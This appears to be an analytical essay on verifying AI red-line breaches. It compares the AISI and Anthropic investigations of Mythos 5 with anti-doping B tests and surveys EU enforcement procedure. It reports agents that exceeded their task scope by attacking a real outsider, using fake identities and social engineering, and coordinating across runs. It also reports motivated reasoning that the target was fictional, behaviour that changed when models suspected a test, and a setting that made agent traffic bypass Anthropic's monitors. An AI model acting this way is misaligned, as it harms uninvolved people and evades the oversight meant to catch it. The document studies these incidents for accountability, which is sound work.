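AISI had chosen several of the conditions that made this possible. It had turned on internet access so that agents could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure what the models could do without them. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed that instruction. It also had no real-time monitoring of the runs.

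Some of the instructions wrongly put the intended route off limits, which left the agent with no permitted solution. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 received these flawed instructions in ten runs and tried to attack the forbidden route in seven of them. AISI conceded that its design had partly enabled the behaviour, but added that an agent sometimes misbehaved even when it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly.

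The 43 runs of Mythos 5 may not have been independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

### How AISI rebuilt the case

AISI held the transcripts because it had run the test. Under terms it agreed with Anthropic, a few researchers on each side could read them in full, while a larger group saw copies without the sensitive details. Järviniemi and colleagues, who investigated for AISI, used the full versions.

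The researchers restarted the task from the point in the worst run where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, and let it continue for up to 50 turns. To do this, they produced a summary of the run up to that point, like the one a model writes so it can continue a long task after filling up the text it can handle at once. A second AI model simulated the replies from websites and other computers, so nothing reached the real internet.

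The researchers then varied how clearly the summary showed that the maintainer was a real outsider. They added between 0 and 16 clarifications, in steps of two, and ran each version 25 times, for 225 runs per model. With all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 still continued the attack every time. When they also added a section ordering it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs. The ten models tested this way continued the attack in 42% of runs overall, and Opus 5.5 was the only one that never did.

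In a parallel experiment, the researchers questioned the model instead of letting it resume the task. Given about four or more clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. When it claimed that the maintainer was fictional, its reasons were often bad. It frequently pointed to a project file meant for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers have such files. In 12% of its answers, it cited the 2026 date as evidence of a simulation.

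Järviniemi and colleagues think this was probably motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue the task. They had no information about how Anthropic had trained the model, so their evidence for the cause is indirect. Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026) also reports AISI's caution that the reasoning may have caused the attack or may only have justified a plan the model was already following.

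In the other half of the investigation, AISI tested whether the July run was a fluke. It used its set of 100 invented hacking challenges, which it first published in September in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). Each challenge began with a summary of earlier failed attempts and gave the model a permitted target.

| Model | Developer | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
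|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% |

The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because it reached its text limit before the test ended in 153 of its 200 runs. A low rate also did not always mean that a model objected to attacking. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 held back, the main reason in their written reasoning was a practical obstacle, such as being unable to open an account. The other five mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope.

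### Anthropic's investigation of its own model

Anthropic announced its own inquiry in August, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). It was already examining four similar incidents from its own testing. In its September report on those incidents, it promised to assess the AISI transcripts as well. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says the company did this analysis independently.

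Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that Anthropic focused on the same run as AISI but resampled it many times from several points, using a Claude model to simulate the outside world.

| Where Anthropic restarted the run | What it changed | Result for Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Early, before the attack | Nothing | Began the attack in 83% of runs |
| Early, before the attack | Added a note to the model's own reasoning that real people might be harmed | Began the attack in 13% |
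| Middle or late in the attack | Nothing | Stopped by itself in 2% |
| Middle or late in the attack | Added evidence that the developers were real | Stopped in 5% |

Anthropic hypothesizes that an attack gains a kind of momentum. Anthropic also put newer models into the early part of the run, including Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and an internal research model. They began the attack between 0% and 13% of the time.

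Anthropic called Mythos 5's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" and said it had never seen the model attempt this kind of social engineering on real people in any earlier incident or internal test. In mitigation, it said that the model had tried permitted methods first, and that the faulty instructions had made success by those methods very difficult or impossible. It added that the safeguards on Fable 5, its public model, would have flagged the attack at once had they been running.

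Anthropic also listed weaknesses in its method. The restarted runs may not have matched the original environment, and the newer models had to continue from text Mythos 5 had written. AI classifiers scored the results, and staff could not fully check those scores by hand.

### Do the two sets of results conflict?

The AISI and Anthropic results seem to conflict on one point. AISI found that telling Mythos 5 the maintainer was real made no difference, while Anthropic found that a note about harm to real people cut the attack rate from 83% to 13%.

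The difference is mostly timing. AISI restarted the run when the attack was already under way, so its results should match those from Anthropic's later restarts, and they do. If Mythos 5 stops by itself in 5% of runs, there is about a 28% chance that it won't stop in any of 25 runs. The edits also differed. Anthropic put its early note in the model's own reasoning, while AISI's clarifications were mostly facts in a summary. The experiments don't show how much each difference contributed.

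A tribunal would conclude that Mythos 5 ignores warnings if it saw only AISI's experiment, but that it usually heeds them if it saw only Anthropic's early restarts. Each side could choose a starting point that helped its case without falsifying anything, so the parties would need to agree on one before the first run.

### Why did newer models behave better?

Both investigations found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested and that Anthropic's later models attacked much less. Anthropic suggests that better training may be part of the reason. This is compatible with AISI's doubts, since training could have improved the models while their suspicion of being tested made the improvement look larger than it was.

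AISI has a little direct evidence for its alternative. Järviniemi and colleagues thought that suspecting a test of its conduct might partly explain why Opus 5.5 never attacked in the rebuilt July run. When models voiced that suspicion, they generally held back. But the researchers inferred this from reading transcripts by hand, and nobody removed the suspicion to see whether the models would then attack.

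Mythos 5.1's results don't fit either explanation easily. It attacked in 0.3% of the invented challenges, but when AISI had it take over Mythos 5's half-finished attack, it frequently continued, even with clarifications that led it to say, when asked, that a real person would be harmed. Momentum may carry over to an attack that another model began, or a summary of a real run may look less like a test of conduct than an invented challenge does. The size of the improvement depends on which experiment is used to measure it.

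Anthropic is better placed to settle this, because it knows what changed in training between the two models and AISI doesn't. It also has a commercial interest in finding that the model behaves well, because customers would rather buy such a model than one that has learned to recognise when it is being tested. Its explanation may well be right, but a tribunal would want to see the training records and not just the company's interpretation of them.

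### The tester as a party to the dispute

AISI wrote the instructions, opened the internet connection and ran the agents, whereas a doping laboratory plays no part in what an athlete takes. The programmer Willison (2026) said that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies". If a red line forbade anyone to operate an AI system that attacks outsiders, AISI might be among the accused.

That gave each organisation a reason to stress the other's share of the blame, AISI by pointing to the model and Anthropic by pointing to the set-up. But AISI admitted that its settings had contributed, and Anthropic condemned its own model's dishonesty. Such admissions are more believable than the parts of each report that suit its publisher.

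Outsiders disagreed about how badly AISI had done. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that "you just don't test without monitoring". Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, called the experiment good science and reasonable practice, but he also thought purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start. Some commentators suspected that developers were staging such failures for publicity or to bring in rules that would hurt competitors. The security expert Bruce Schneier dismissed the idea that companies were setting up their own models to fail, according to Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

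### How it compares with a B test

| Feature of a B test | What happened here | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Same system | Both re-ran a model called Mythos 5 | Probably |
| Same conditions | Simulated internet, restarted partway through one run | No |
| Sealed evidence | AISI kept the transcripts, and outsiders had some records | Partly |
| Accused present | Anthropic read the transcripts and ran its own tests | Yes, in another form |
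| Neutral tester | The organisation that ran the original test, and the developer | No |
| Agreed rule for confirmation | None | No |

AISI's report names its models but gives no hash of their weights or configuration. There is no sign that Mythos 5 changed between July and October, but readers have to trust that it didn't.

The conditions had changed a great deal. AISI could not reasonably attack the same maintainer again, and it had worked with GitHub, which hosts the project, to remove what the agent had left there. It also rewrote parts of the model's summary, replacing its description of the maintainer as a "persona" with neutral wording to study the effect of accurate information. That made sense for this purpose, but it means AISI was not testing the agent exactly as it was in July.

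Neither investigation measured the original rate again. Both started partway through a run that had gone badly, or with notes describing previous failures, which probably raised the rates. The figures of 60% and 83% show that the July attack was not a fluke, but they neither confirm nor refute the claim that Mythos 5 misbehaves in about a fifth of runs of the original test.

The evidence had no seal in the anti-doping sense, but this didn't matter because Anthropic accepted the transcripts as genuine. GitHub had also confirmed that some of the agents' actions broke its terms of service. If the red line had forbidden the act itself, this evidence would have established the breach in August without a re-run. A more combative developer could have disputed any actions that took place only on AISI's own machines, where the transcripts were the main record.

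Anthropic had far more opportunity to respond than an athlete does. It could read the raw record, test the system itself, discuss the findings with its accuser and publish on the same day. AISI's report mentions no similar arrangement with OpenAI, although it gives attack rates for three OpenAI models. It also doesn't mention anyone from Anthropic watching AISI's runs, but the company had less need to because it had the transcripts and the model.

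AISI was in a weaker position than a WADA laboratory, because athletes can't decide whether the laboratory gets their next sample. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released the model in early September, while both inquiries were under way, without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. Anthropic may have had an ordinary reason, and AISI did include the model in its October report. But a tester that relies on the accused for early access risks losing that access if it is harsh.

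The two investigations also shared a possible source of error. AISI used Anthropic's Opus 5 to simulate the outside world and classify the results, and Anthropic used a Claude model to simulate the outside world in its own tests. If Claude models are bad at simulating websites, or too lenient or too strict in judging one another, the second investigation could repeat the first one's mistake, much as a dirty collection vessel would contaminate both sample bottles.

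An outside reviewer could check for this. In August, AISI said it intended to have METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, review the incident independently, and in October it was sharing transcripts and access with METR for that purpose. The two main parties therefore published before METR's review. METR could add most by re-running the case with a simulator and a classifier from another company, since rereading the same transcripts would only show whether AISI had interpreted them correctly.

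Finally, nobody had said in advance what would count as confirmation. This hardly matters for Mythos 5, because 60% would exceed almost any limit. It matters more for Opus 4.8, which created a fake identity in 27% of the invented challenges but tried to deliver malicious code in only 8%. Under a red line that allowed a rate of at most 10%, 200 runs would put Opus 4.8 clearly over the limit if creating a fake identity counted as a breach, but would be inconclusive if only trying to deliver malicious code counted.

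## Testers and rights of reply that exist for AI today

AISI shared its transcripts with Anthropic under terms the two had agreed. In a less friendly dispute, a developer would depend on existing testers and legal rights. Many testers exist, but nobody seems to accredit them for this kind of work. The EU's detailed rules for developers under investigation include no right to a second test.

### Government institutes and their joint tests

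Nine countries and the EU belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies that test AI. AISI is the British member. The best evidence of these bodies' reliability comes from three joint tests they ran in 2024 and 2025 to compare methods.

In the first, the British, American and Singaporean institutes all tested the same model, Llama 3.1 405B. They gave it school maths problems and a reading test in which some questions have no answer. These are the scores in Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024):

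| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, before the institutes compared notes | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Maths, afterwards | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Reading | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

When the institutes shared their code and logs, they found that they had set different limits on how long the model could reason and used different rules for extracting its final answer from the text. Fixing these differences raised the model's maths score in Singapore's test by 6.3 points, with no change to the model itself. Singapore might never have noticed the problem if it had tested alone.

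The institutes deliberately ran the reading test in different ways. The American institute had the model reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions, while the other two gave only basic ones. The American score was 9.4 points above the British one, and the stated margins of error were under half a point each, so luck doesn't explain the gap. If a red line had forbidden the release of any model that scored above 80 on this test, Llama would have crossed it in the United States but not in Britain or Singapore. Each institute could have repeated its own test and reached the same verdict.

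These were easy cases because a maths problem has a right answer. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third joint test, which dealt with AI agents. Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two models on hacking puzzles, with ten attempts at each puzzle. In one set of 79 puzzles, the first model solved 39 on some attempts but not on others, and the second model had mixed results on 45. A single retest could therefore have contradicted the original result by chance on about half of the puzzles.

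This exercise is less informative about how closely the institutes agree, because they started from a common baseline and then each varied different settings. The report also contains an inconsistency. In the detailed analysis, a higher temperature hurts Model E and leaves Model F unaffected, but the summary of findings reverses these results. This does little harm in a paper about methods, but Floyd Landis's lawyers would have used a similar error to challenge the evidence against him.

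The other half of the exercise tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. Two AI models judged the agents' conduct, and human annotators checked the verdicts. In Farsi, the AI judges disagreed with the annotators in 22% and 27% of cases. A developer accused because of an AI judge's verdict would have good reason to ask for a human verdict.

Not every member of the network could take the laboratory's place. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institutes that led the joint tests also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya wrote new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but no record shows Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three. The public records don't show whether they were unable to or whether the members had divided up the work. Either way, a country that wanted its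 own retest might have to borrow another country's computers and access to the model, and perhaps the scoring program that produced the accusation.

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published a best-practice guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The network advises evaluators to keep full logs of the model's answers and the judge's decisions, and to record the model version, the provider, the exact version of the test code and every relevant setting. It also advises them to run each item several times and check AI judges against human ones. Evaluators should adjust their prompts on one part of the questions, typically 70–80%, and save the rest for the final test, so that they can't tune the prompts to the questions that count.

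An evaluator who followed this advice would have most of what an athlete's expert looks for in a documentation package. The guide is voluntary, though, and it doesn't cover tests of agents, tests of how likely a model is to misbehave, or red-teaming. It says many of its practices apply to agents too, but the tests in the Mythos 5 case fall outside its scope, as would those in many other red-line disputes.

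### Private evaluators and accreditation

Companies and non-profits such as METR and Apollo Research also test models, often under contract with the developer. Some of their staff helped write *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, while at the highest they can rule out any significant deception by the company.

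The first level is the best of current practice. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second, which involves more access to private information and less reliance on the company's word, as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They think the top two levels are not yet feasible. This is a problem for red-line disputes, because an accuser who suspects that the developer swapped the model or edited the logs needs assurance that only the top level provides. Unlike an ordinary safety audit, a retest in a bitter dispute between two states can't start by assuming some good faith.

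Brundage and colleagues also want an accreditation programme for AI auditors and an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. They model this body on the one that oversees company auditors in the United States. The evaluators among them stand to gain from a larger market for audits, though accreditation would also expose their work to more scrutiny.

As of early December 2026, no accreditation scheme for testing frontier models for dangerous behaviour seems to exist, but American legislators have started to propose some. A New York State Senate bill would give a state office until July 2028 to adopt rules for accrediting outside verifiers, who would need technical expertise and a way to handle conflicts of interest. The California State Assembly's *SB 813* provides for a state agency to designate "independent verification organisations", and a federal bill, the U.S. House of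 Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026), uses the same term. Illinois will require developers with annual revenues above $500 million to use third-party evaluators from January 2028, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

AEF-1, a standard for independent AI evaluations, sets minimum conditions for an evaluator's access, resources, freedom of analysis and openness about methods. An evaluator can meet all of these conditions and still get the wrong answer. WADA's accreditation does more, because it depends partly on how well laboratories analyze samples whose contents WADA knows.

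There doesn't seem to be a blind proficiency test for AI evaluators either. The network's joint tests don't count, because everyone knew they were tests and nobody knew the model's true score beforehand. An organiser would need models with planted faults, such as one trained to leak a password in 5% of runs, and some sound models to check whether evaluators report faults that aren't there. Evaluators would have to receive these models among their ordinary work without knowing which was which. Until someone runs such a test, an evaluator's false-positive rate is mostly a guess.

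### Assessors inside the companies

Some private evaluators now work inside the companies they assess. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that six METR staff had access similar to that of its employees. It compared the six to bank examiners who work inside a bank. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
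|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request delays |

METR's terms at Anthropic look somewhat stronger, but Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish. Much depends on how each company uses its power to redact. If a company removed the system prompt from a report on a disputed incident, readers couldn't tell whether the model had misbehaved on its own initiative or followed a badly written instruction.

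Embedded assessors could be excellent witnesses in a dispute, because they may know which configuration was running at the time of the alleged breach. They are less suitable as the neutral laboratory. The developer admits them voluntarily, so an accuser might suspect them of favouring the developer to keep their access. WADA's laboratories depend on the organisations that bring the charges, whereas an AI evaluator usually depends on the accused.

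A tester also needs someone to act on the results. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that have no frontier developer of their own. Almost none of the bodies that evaluate AI there had power to act on their findings. Only the EU imposed a binding evaluation duty on model developers.

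### From a request for information to a fine

The European Commission enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, mainly through its AI Office. Under Article 91 it can ask a developer for documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. It must state the legal basis and purpose of the request and set a deadline. A developer that supplies wrong or misleading information can be fined for that alone.

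Under Article 92, the Commission may evaluate a model if the information it has gathered isn't enough, or if it wants to investigate risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. It can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. A developer that refuses access risks a fine, much as an athlete who refuses to give a sample commits a doping offence even without a positive test.

Article 94 is a single sentence that applies the protections in an older EU regulation on product checks, according to SpringLex's *Article 94 Procedural rights of economic operators of the general-purpose AI model* (2024). Under that regulation, authorities must give exact grounds for a decision and explain how to challenge it. They must also give the company at least ten working days to respond before they act, unless the matter is urgent.

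Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* explains. The 3% figure is higher once turnover passes €500 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and let the developer reply. The Court of Justice of the EU can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

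The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed procedure. It took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The regulation lets the Commission demand access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers that host it, and ask for everything the developer's own staff can see. This is far more than an outside tester usually gets, and it would be enough to examine a full configuration instead of just the weights.

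In urgent cases, the Commission can also keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. It needs only an initial finding that the developer has broken the rules and a risk of serious damage. An athlete faces a similar suspension after a positive A sample, but a B sample that does not confirm the result can end it.

The Commission normally has five years from the conduct in question to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, excluding time the case spends in court. A developer that deleted an old model after two years might therefore have nothing left to test when it needed to defend itself.

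### Can the developer attend, repeat or contest a test?

| Right | Athlete under WADA's 2027 rules | Developer under the EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| Object to the tester | No say in the choice of laboratory or witness | May object that an expert lacks independence or competence |
| Watch | May see the B bottle opened, and the analysis if the laboratory agrees | No right to attend |
| Second test | May request the B test before a deadline | No right to one, but may submit its own results |
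| See the records | May request the documentation package | May see the file after the preliminary findings |
| Reply | Hearing, then an appeal, often to CAS | Written observations, then the EU courts |

The Commission can exclude the developer from an evaluation and also make it switch off any logging that would record the test. There is good reason for this, since a developer that saw the questions could train its model to pass, or could identify the tester's account and treat it differently. But it also means that the only record of the test may be the Commission's own. Letting the accuser hold all the evidence isn't obviously better than leaving it all with the accused, which few people would want after Sochi and Moscow. A signed copy kept by a third party would protect both sides.

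Developers can object to an expert, which athletes cannot do, but this right may not achieve much. In assessing an expert's independence, the Commission considers any contracts the expert has had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the people who know these systems best may be the easiest to object to. But an objection alone gives the Commission grounds to end an appointment only if it "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't meet the criteria. A developer with reasonable but inconclusive doubts would probably have to accept the expert.

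After the preliminary findings, the developer has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes of evidence. The Commission's rules don't provide for an oral hearing, so a developer would have to put its questions in writing. An athlete's lawyer can cross-examine the laboratory's scientists, which is how some of the gaps in Landis's records were found.

The developer has one large advantage over an athlete, who can't provide another sample from a past date. If it kept the configuration, it can rerun the test as often as it likes and send the Commission the results. A clean result from the accused's own computers would be convincing only with the logs and settings behind it, but the developer could at least show, for example, that a scoring program had misclassified a refusal as consent.

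To do that, the developer needs to know exactly what the Commission did. It receives every document that the preliminary findings mention, but the Commission may black out business secrets and other confidential information, which might well include an outside expert's test questions. Normally, only named lawyers and technical experts from outside the company can see the unredacted file, and they can't tell the developer what they read. Within a week of getting access, they can ask the Commission to release more of the file to the developer.

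This is nearly the reverse of the problem in sport, where the scientists who know doping tests best can't testify for the athlete. With AI, the engineers who know the model best can't see all the evidence against it. A good outside expert could partly make up for this, as Peter Bol's did. But the expert would still need to run the secret questions on the developer's model without revealing them to the developer, and the Commission's rules don't explain how.

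### The Anthropic and OpenAI inquiries

The first test of these rules may come soon. In October the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about AI agents that had escaped test environments and hacked other organisations. Among other things, it asked whether any victims were in the EU. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had only asked for information and was still assessing the replies.

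The AI Act exempts research, and the hacking happened during tests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers disagreed about whether the Act applied to the hacking. According to Stanciuc, the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

If the Commission takes that view, rerunning the models would settle very little, because both companies have already disclosed that their agents broke into other systems. The dispute would be about what their staff knew, which risks they considered and what precautions they took, and the evidence for that is in emails, risk assessments and server settings. The case would be more like a charge of using a drug than a charge based on a positive sample. A right to a second test matters most when a developer denies that the behaviour happened, or when the Commission relies on new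 tests of its own.

### Do testers have to reveal their failed attempts?

When someone produces a damning answer from a chatbot, the accused developer will want to know how many other prompts that person tried. American judges considered this in a copyright case, Tremblay v. OpenAI. Before a group of writers sued, their lawyers asked ChatGPT about the writers' books. The lawyers used some of its summaries as evidence that OpenAI had trained its models on those books. OpenAI asked for all the lawyers' prompts and results, including the failures.

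A magistrate judge ordered the authors to hand over their unsuccessful prompts in June 2024, reasoning that they had given up their right to secrecy by relying on the successful ones. In August the district judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, overturned most of that order. She held that the prompts revealed how the lawyers thought about the case and were therefore opinion work product, which is especially hard for the other side to obtain. The authors had to disclose only the prompts and account settings behind the examples they had used.

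This gives OpenAI enough to check whether those examples are genuine, but not how many prompts the lawyers tried to get them. Suppose a chatbot gives a forbidden answer to 2% of prompts. Someone who tries 100 prompts has an 87% chance of getting at least one such answer, and can show it to a court without the failed attempts. If the rule is about how often the model gives forbidden answers, the court needs the failed attempts too, because nine forbidden answers out of 43 is a rate of 21%, while nine out of 900 is a rate of 1%.

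An athlete is better off in this respect because the documentation package must record any repeat of the B analysis, though the package covers only that athlete's sample.

The Tremblay ruling concerned lawyers preparing a private lawsuit, and an AI tester may not always have the same protection. In American federal courts, a party that hires an expert to testify generally has to disclose the facts and data the expert considered. A party could try to avoid this by having its lawyers do the exploratory testing and giving the expert only the prompts that worked. Requiring testers to register every run before they start would prevent this.

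A developer's access to evidence in the EU is less clear. Developers may see the Commission's file, except for its internal documents. If Commission staff tried 900 prompts and cited nine in their preliminary findings, the developer would receive the documents they cited, subject to redactions. The Commission could argue that the log of the other 891 was an internal document. The developer would rightly reply that it can't defend itself against a rate without knowing how many attempts there were.

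## How a retest with the accused developer present could work

In the EU, the Commission can test a developer's model without the developer present. A retest based on the B test would let the developer attend. No law or treaty provides for such a retest, so the procedure below combines practices from sport, AI testing and arms control.

| Step | Sporting rule it borrows | What has to change |
|---|---|---|
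| 1. Seal | The athlete seals two bottles before anyone tests either | The developer publishes a hash of its whole configuration at every change, chains its logs and leaves an encrypted copy with a depositary |
| 2. Notify | The organisation tells the athlete about the right to a B test and the deadline | The notice comes with the evidence and goes straight to the developer, not only through a ministry |
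| 3. Agree the test | WADA sets out in advance what B must show | The two sides settle the number of runs, the scoring and the limits for each case, because AI has no common method |
| 4. Choose the tester | The laboratory that tested A also tests B | Someone other than the accuser does the test, because nobody accredits AI testers for this work |
| 5. Admit people | The athlete may bring two representatives, and a witness is compulsory only if none of them comes | A witness always attends, and understands the test |
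| 6. Check | The athlete or witness compares the bottle's code with the form | The tester recalculates the hashes in front of everyone |
| 7. Run | The athlete may watch but not interfere | The developer's engineer sees the settings but not the secret questions |
| 8. Reseal | Staff reseal the bottle in front of the athlete | The tester hashes the answers before anyone scores them |
| 9. Sign | An objection to the seal or the code stops the test, but other objections only go on record | A hash that doesn't match stops the test |
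| 10. Release the records | The athlete may ask for the documentation package | The developer's side gets a record of every run, including rehearsals and failures, without asking |
| 11. Decide | A negative B result overrides a positive A result | The result can also be inconclusive |

### An invented accusation

Suppose a red line forbids companies from offering a model that gives usable help with making a nerve agent in response to more than 1% of test requests. The requests come from a pool of 5,000 that specialists wrote to get past a model's safeguards, so ordinary customers would get such help much less often. A regulator sends 1,000 of these requests to a company's hosted model through ordinary accounts and reports that 24 answers gave usable help, a rate of 2.4%. The company says its own tests found far fewer.

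The service signed a receipt for each request, and all 1,000 receipts carry the same configuration hash, so one configuration produced all the answers. The depositary has a copy of that configuration. The right to a retest might be worth little without a copy that the tester can run. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into another company's systems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the investigators could not query the model involved.

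The regulator's notice gives the time of every request. The company's appointed expert, an outsider with security clearance, also receives the requests and answers themselves. The company has ten days to ask for a retest. The cyclist might have to decide before seeing any of the laboratory's data, but an AI company should see the evidence first, because the copy will not degrade while the company reviews it.

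### Agreeing what will count

The two sides then have a week to agree on a protocol. If they fail, a standard one applies, so neither gains by stalling. Brännvall and colleagues suggest something similar for regulatory sandboxes, where a company tests a product under an authority's supervision. The authority could review the attacks, measures and thresholds before the test. This would matter because a company that chooses its own tests has a conflict of interest, as does an accuser that chooses them.

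In this case they agree on 3,000 attempts. For each attempt, software draws a request at random from the whole pool, with repeats allowed, so that the attempts are independent. The result counts as confirmed only if it shows with 95% confidence that the model's true rate is above 1%, and as unconfirmed only if it shows with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%.

| Forbidden answers in 3,000 attempts | Result |
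|---|---|
| 40 or more | Confirmed |
| 21 to 39 | Inconclusive |
| 20 or fewer | Unconfirmed |

If the true rate is 2.4%, the retest will almost certainly confirm the finding. At 1.5%, it will confirm it about 79% of the time. At 0.5%, the chance of an unconfirmed result is about 92%. A real rule on nerve agents might well set a stricter limit, but that would make it harder to clear anyone. If the limit were one in 1,000, even a model that never gave a forbidden answer would need 2,995 attempts to be cleared.

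The protocol also has to say who decides whether an answer is forbidden. Software can set aside plain refusals, which any member of staff can check safely. If that leaves 300 answers, two chemists read each one separately and a third settles their disagreements. The tester adds some answers that other experts have already classified, to measure how often the chemists are wrong. The witness keeps a sealed list of these controls so that nobody can later mistake one for a finding, as Russia did, or pretended to do, after the Salisbury poisoning.

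### Choosing the tester and the witness

Unlike urine, a file can be sent elsewhere without degrading, and the protocol addresses much of the concern about differences in sensitivity, so there is less reason than in sport to have the original tester do the retest.

A public body could keep a list of testers. If the list had five names, the regulator and the company could each strike out two, and the remaining tester would run the retest. This would usually remove the testers that either side most distrusts. The regulator should pay at first and recover the cost from the company if the retest confirms the finding, because a small company might otherwise save money by giving up its right to a retest.

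Adan and colleagues point out that developers currently decide who gets access to their models and in what form. If the tester gets the copy from a depositary, the developer can't use access to pressure the tester in this case, though it still could in future work.

The public body also appoints the witness, who must understand the test well enough to know, for example, whether changing the temperature setting halfway through would matter.

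The company sends the outside expert and an engineer who knows how the service runs. Both need permission to discuss confidential information, because otherwise the engineer might spot a mistake but be unable to explain it without breaking a contract. When Anthropic hired METR to investigate its incidents, the agreement allowed Anthropic's employees to share confidential information with METR.

### Should the developer be there?

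The case for letting the company's people in depends on three premises:

1. They can spot errors that others would miss.
2. They can point out these errors without steering the result.
3. The company will accept a result that its own people have watched the tester produce.

There is some evidence that they can spot errors. Charnock and colleagues describe a March 2026 trial in which one METR employee spent three weeks testing the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR found several previously unknown flaws and said that some would have been "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. In one case, changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic so that it bypassed the monitors entirely.

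A tester who lacks that knowledge can easily set a system up wrongly. Suppose the company's engineer notices at a rehearsal that the tester has loaded the model without the filter that checks finished answers. Without that correction, the retest would have measured a system that no customer ever used. Testers also make mistakes with their own equipment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that a misconfiguration in another organisation's test environment gave Anthropic's models internet access in three incidents. Someone who checked the connection before the run might have found the mistake.

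But an outsider found the flaws in Anthropic's monitoring, after learning what Anthropic's engineers already knew. And Singapore's institute discovered that its maths scores were too low when it compared code and logs with other institutes, without having them watch. The premise is a good argument for letting the engineer inspect the set-up and rehearse, but a much weaker one for letting the engineer sit through 3,000 attempts.

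The claim that the company's people won't steer the result is harder to defend. Brundage and colleagues want secure test environments that prevent a company from observing or influencing tests at all, so that it can't train its models to pass them. Observing a test wouldn't help the model being tested, because a sealed copy doesn't learn. But it could help the company's next model, so the engineer should never see the requests.

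Other precautions limit the engineer's influence on the test. The engineer has no keyboard and must put any objection to the set-up in writing before the first counted attempt. If the engineer and the tester disagree about a setting, the tester uses the one in the sealed configuration, however confident the engineer sounds. Once counting starts, only a fault listed in the protocol, such as a crashed machine, can stop the test, and the witness decides whether one has occurred. If so, the tester records the reason and discards the affected attempts, much as a laboratory nullifies a failed B analysis.

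Nobody should see a running total, since the company's staff could otherwise falsely claim a fault whenever the count approached 40. If the true rate is 1.5%, a single test confirms the finding 79% of the time. A company that could get two restarts by raising trivial objections would avoid confirmation about half the time.

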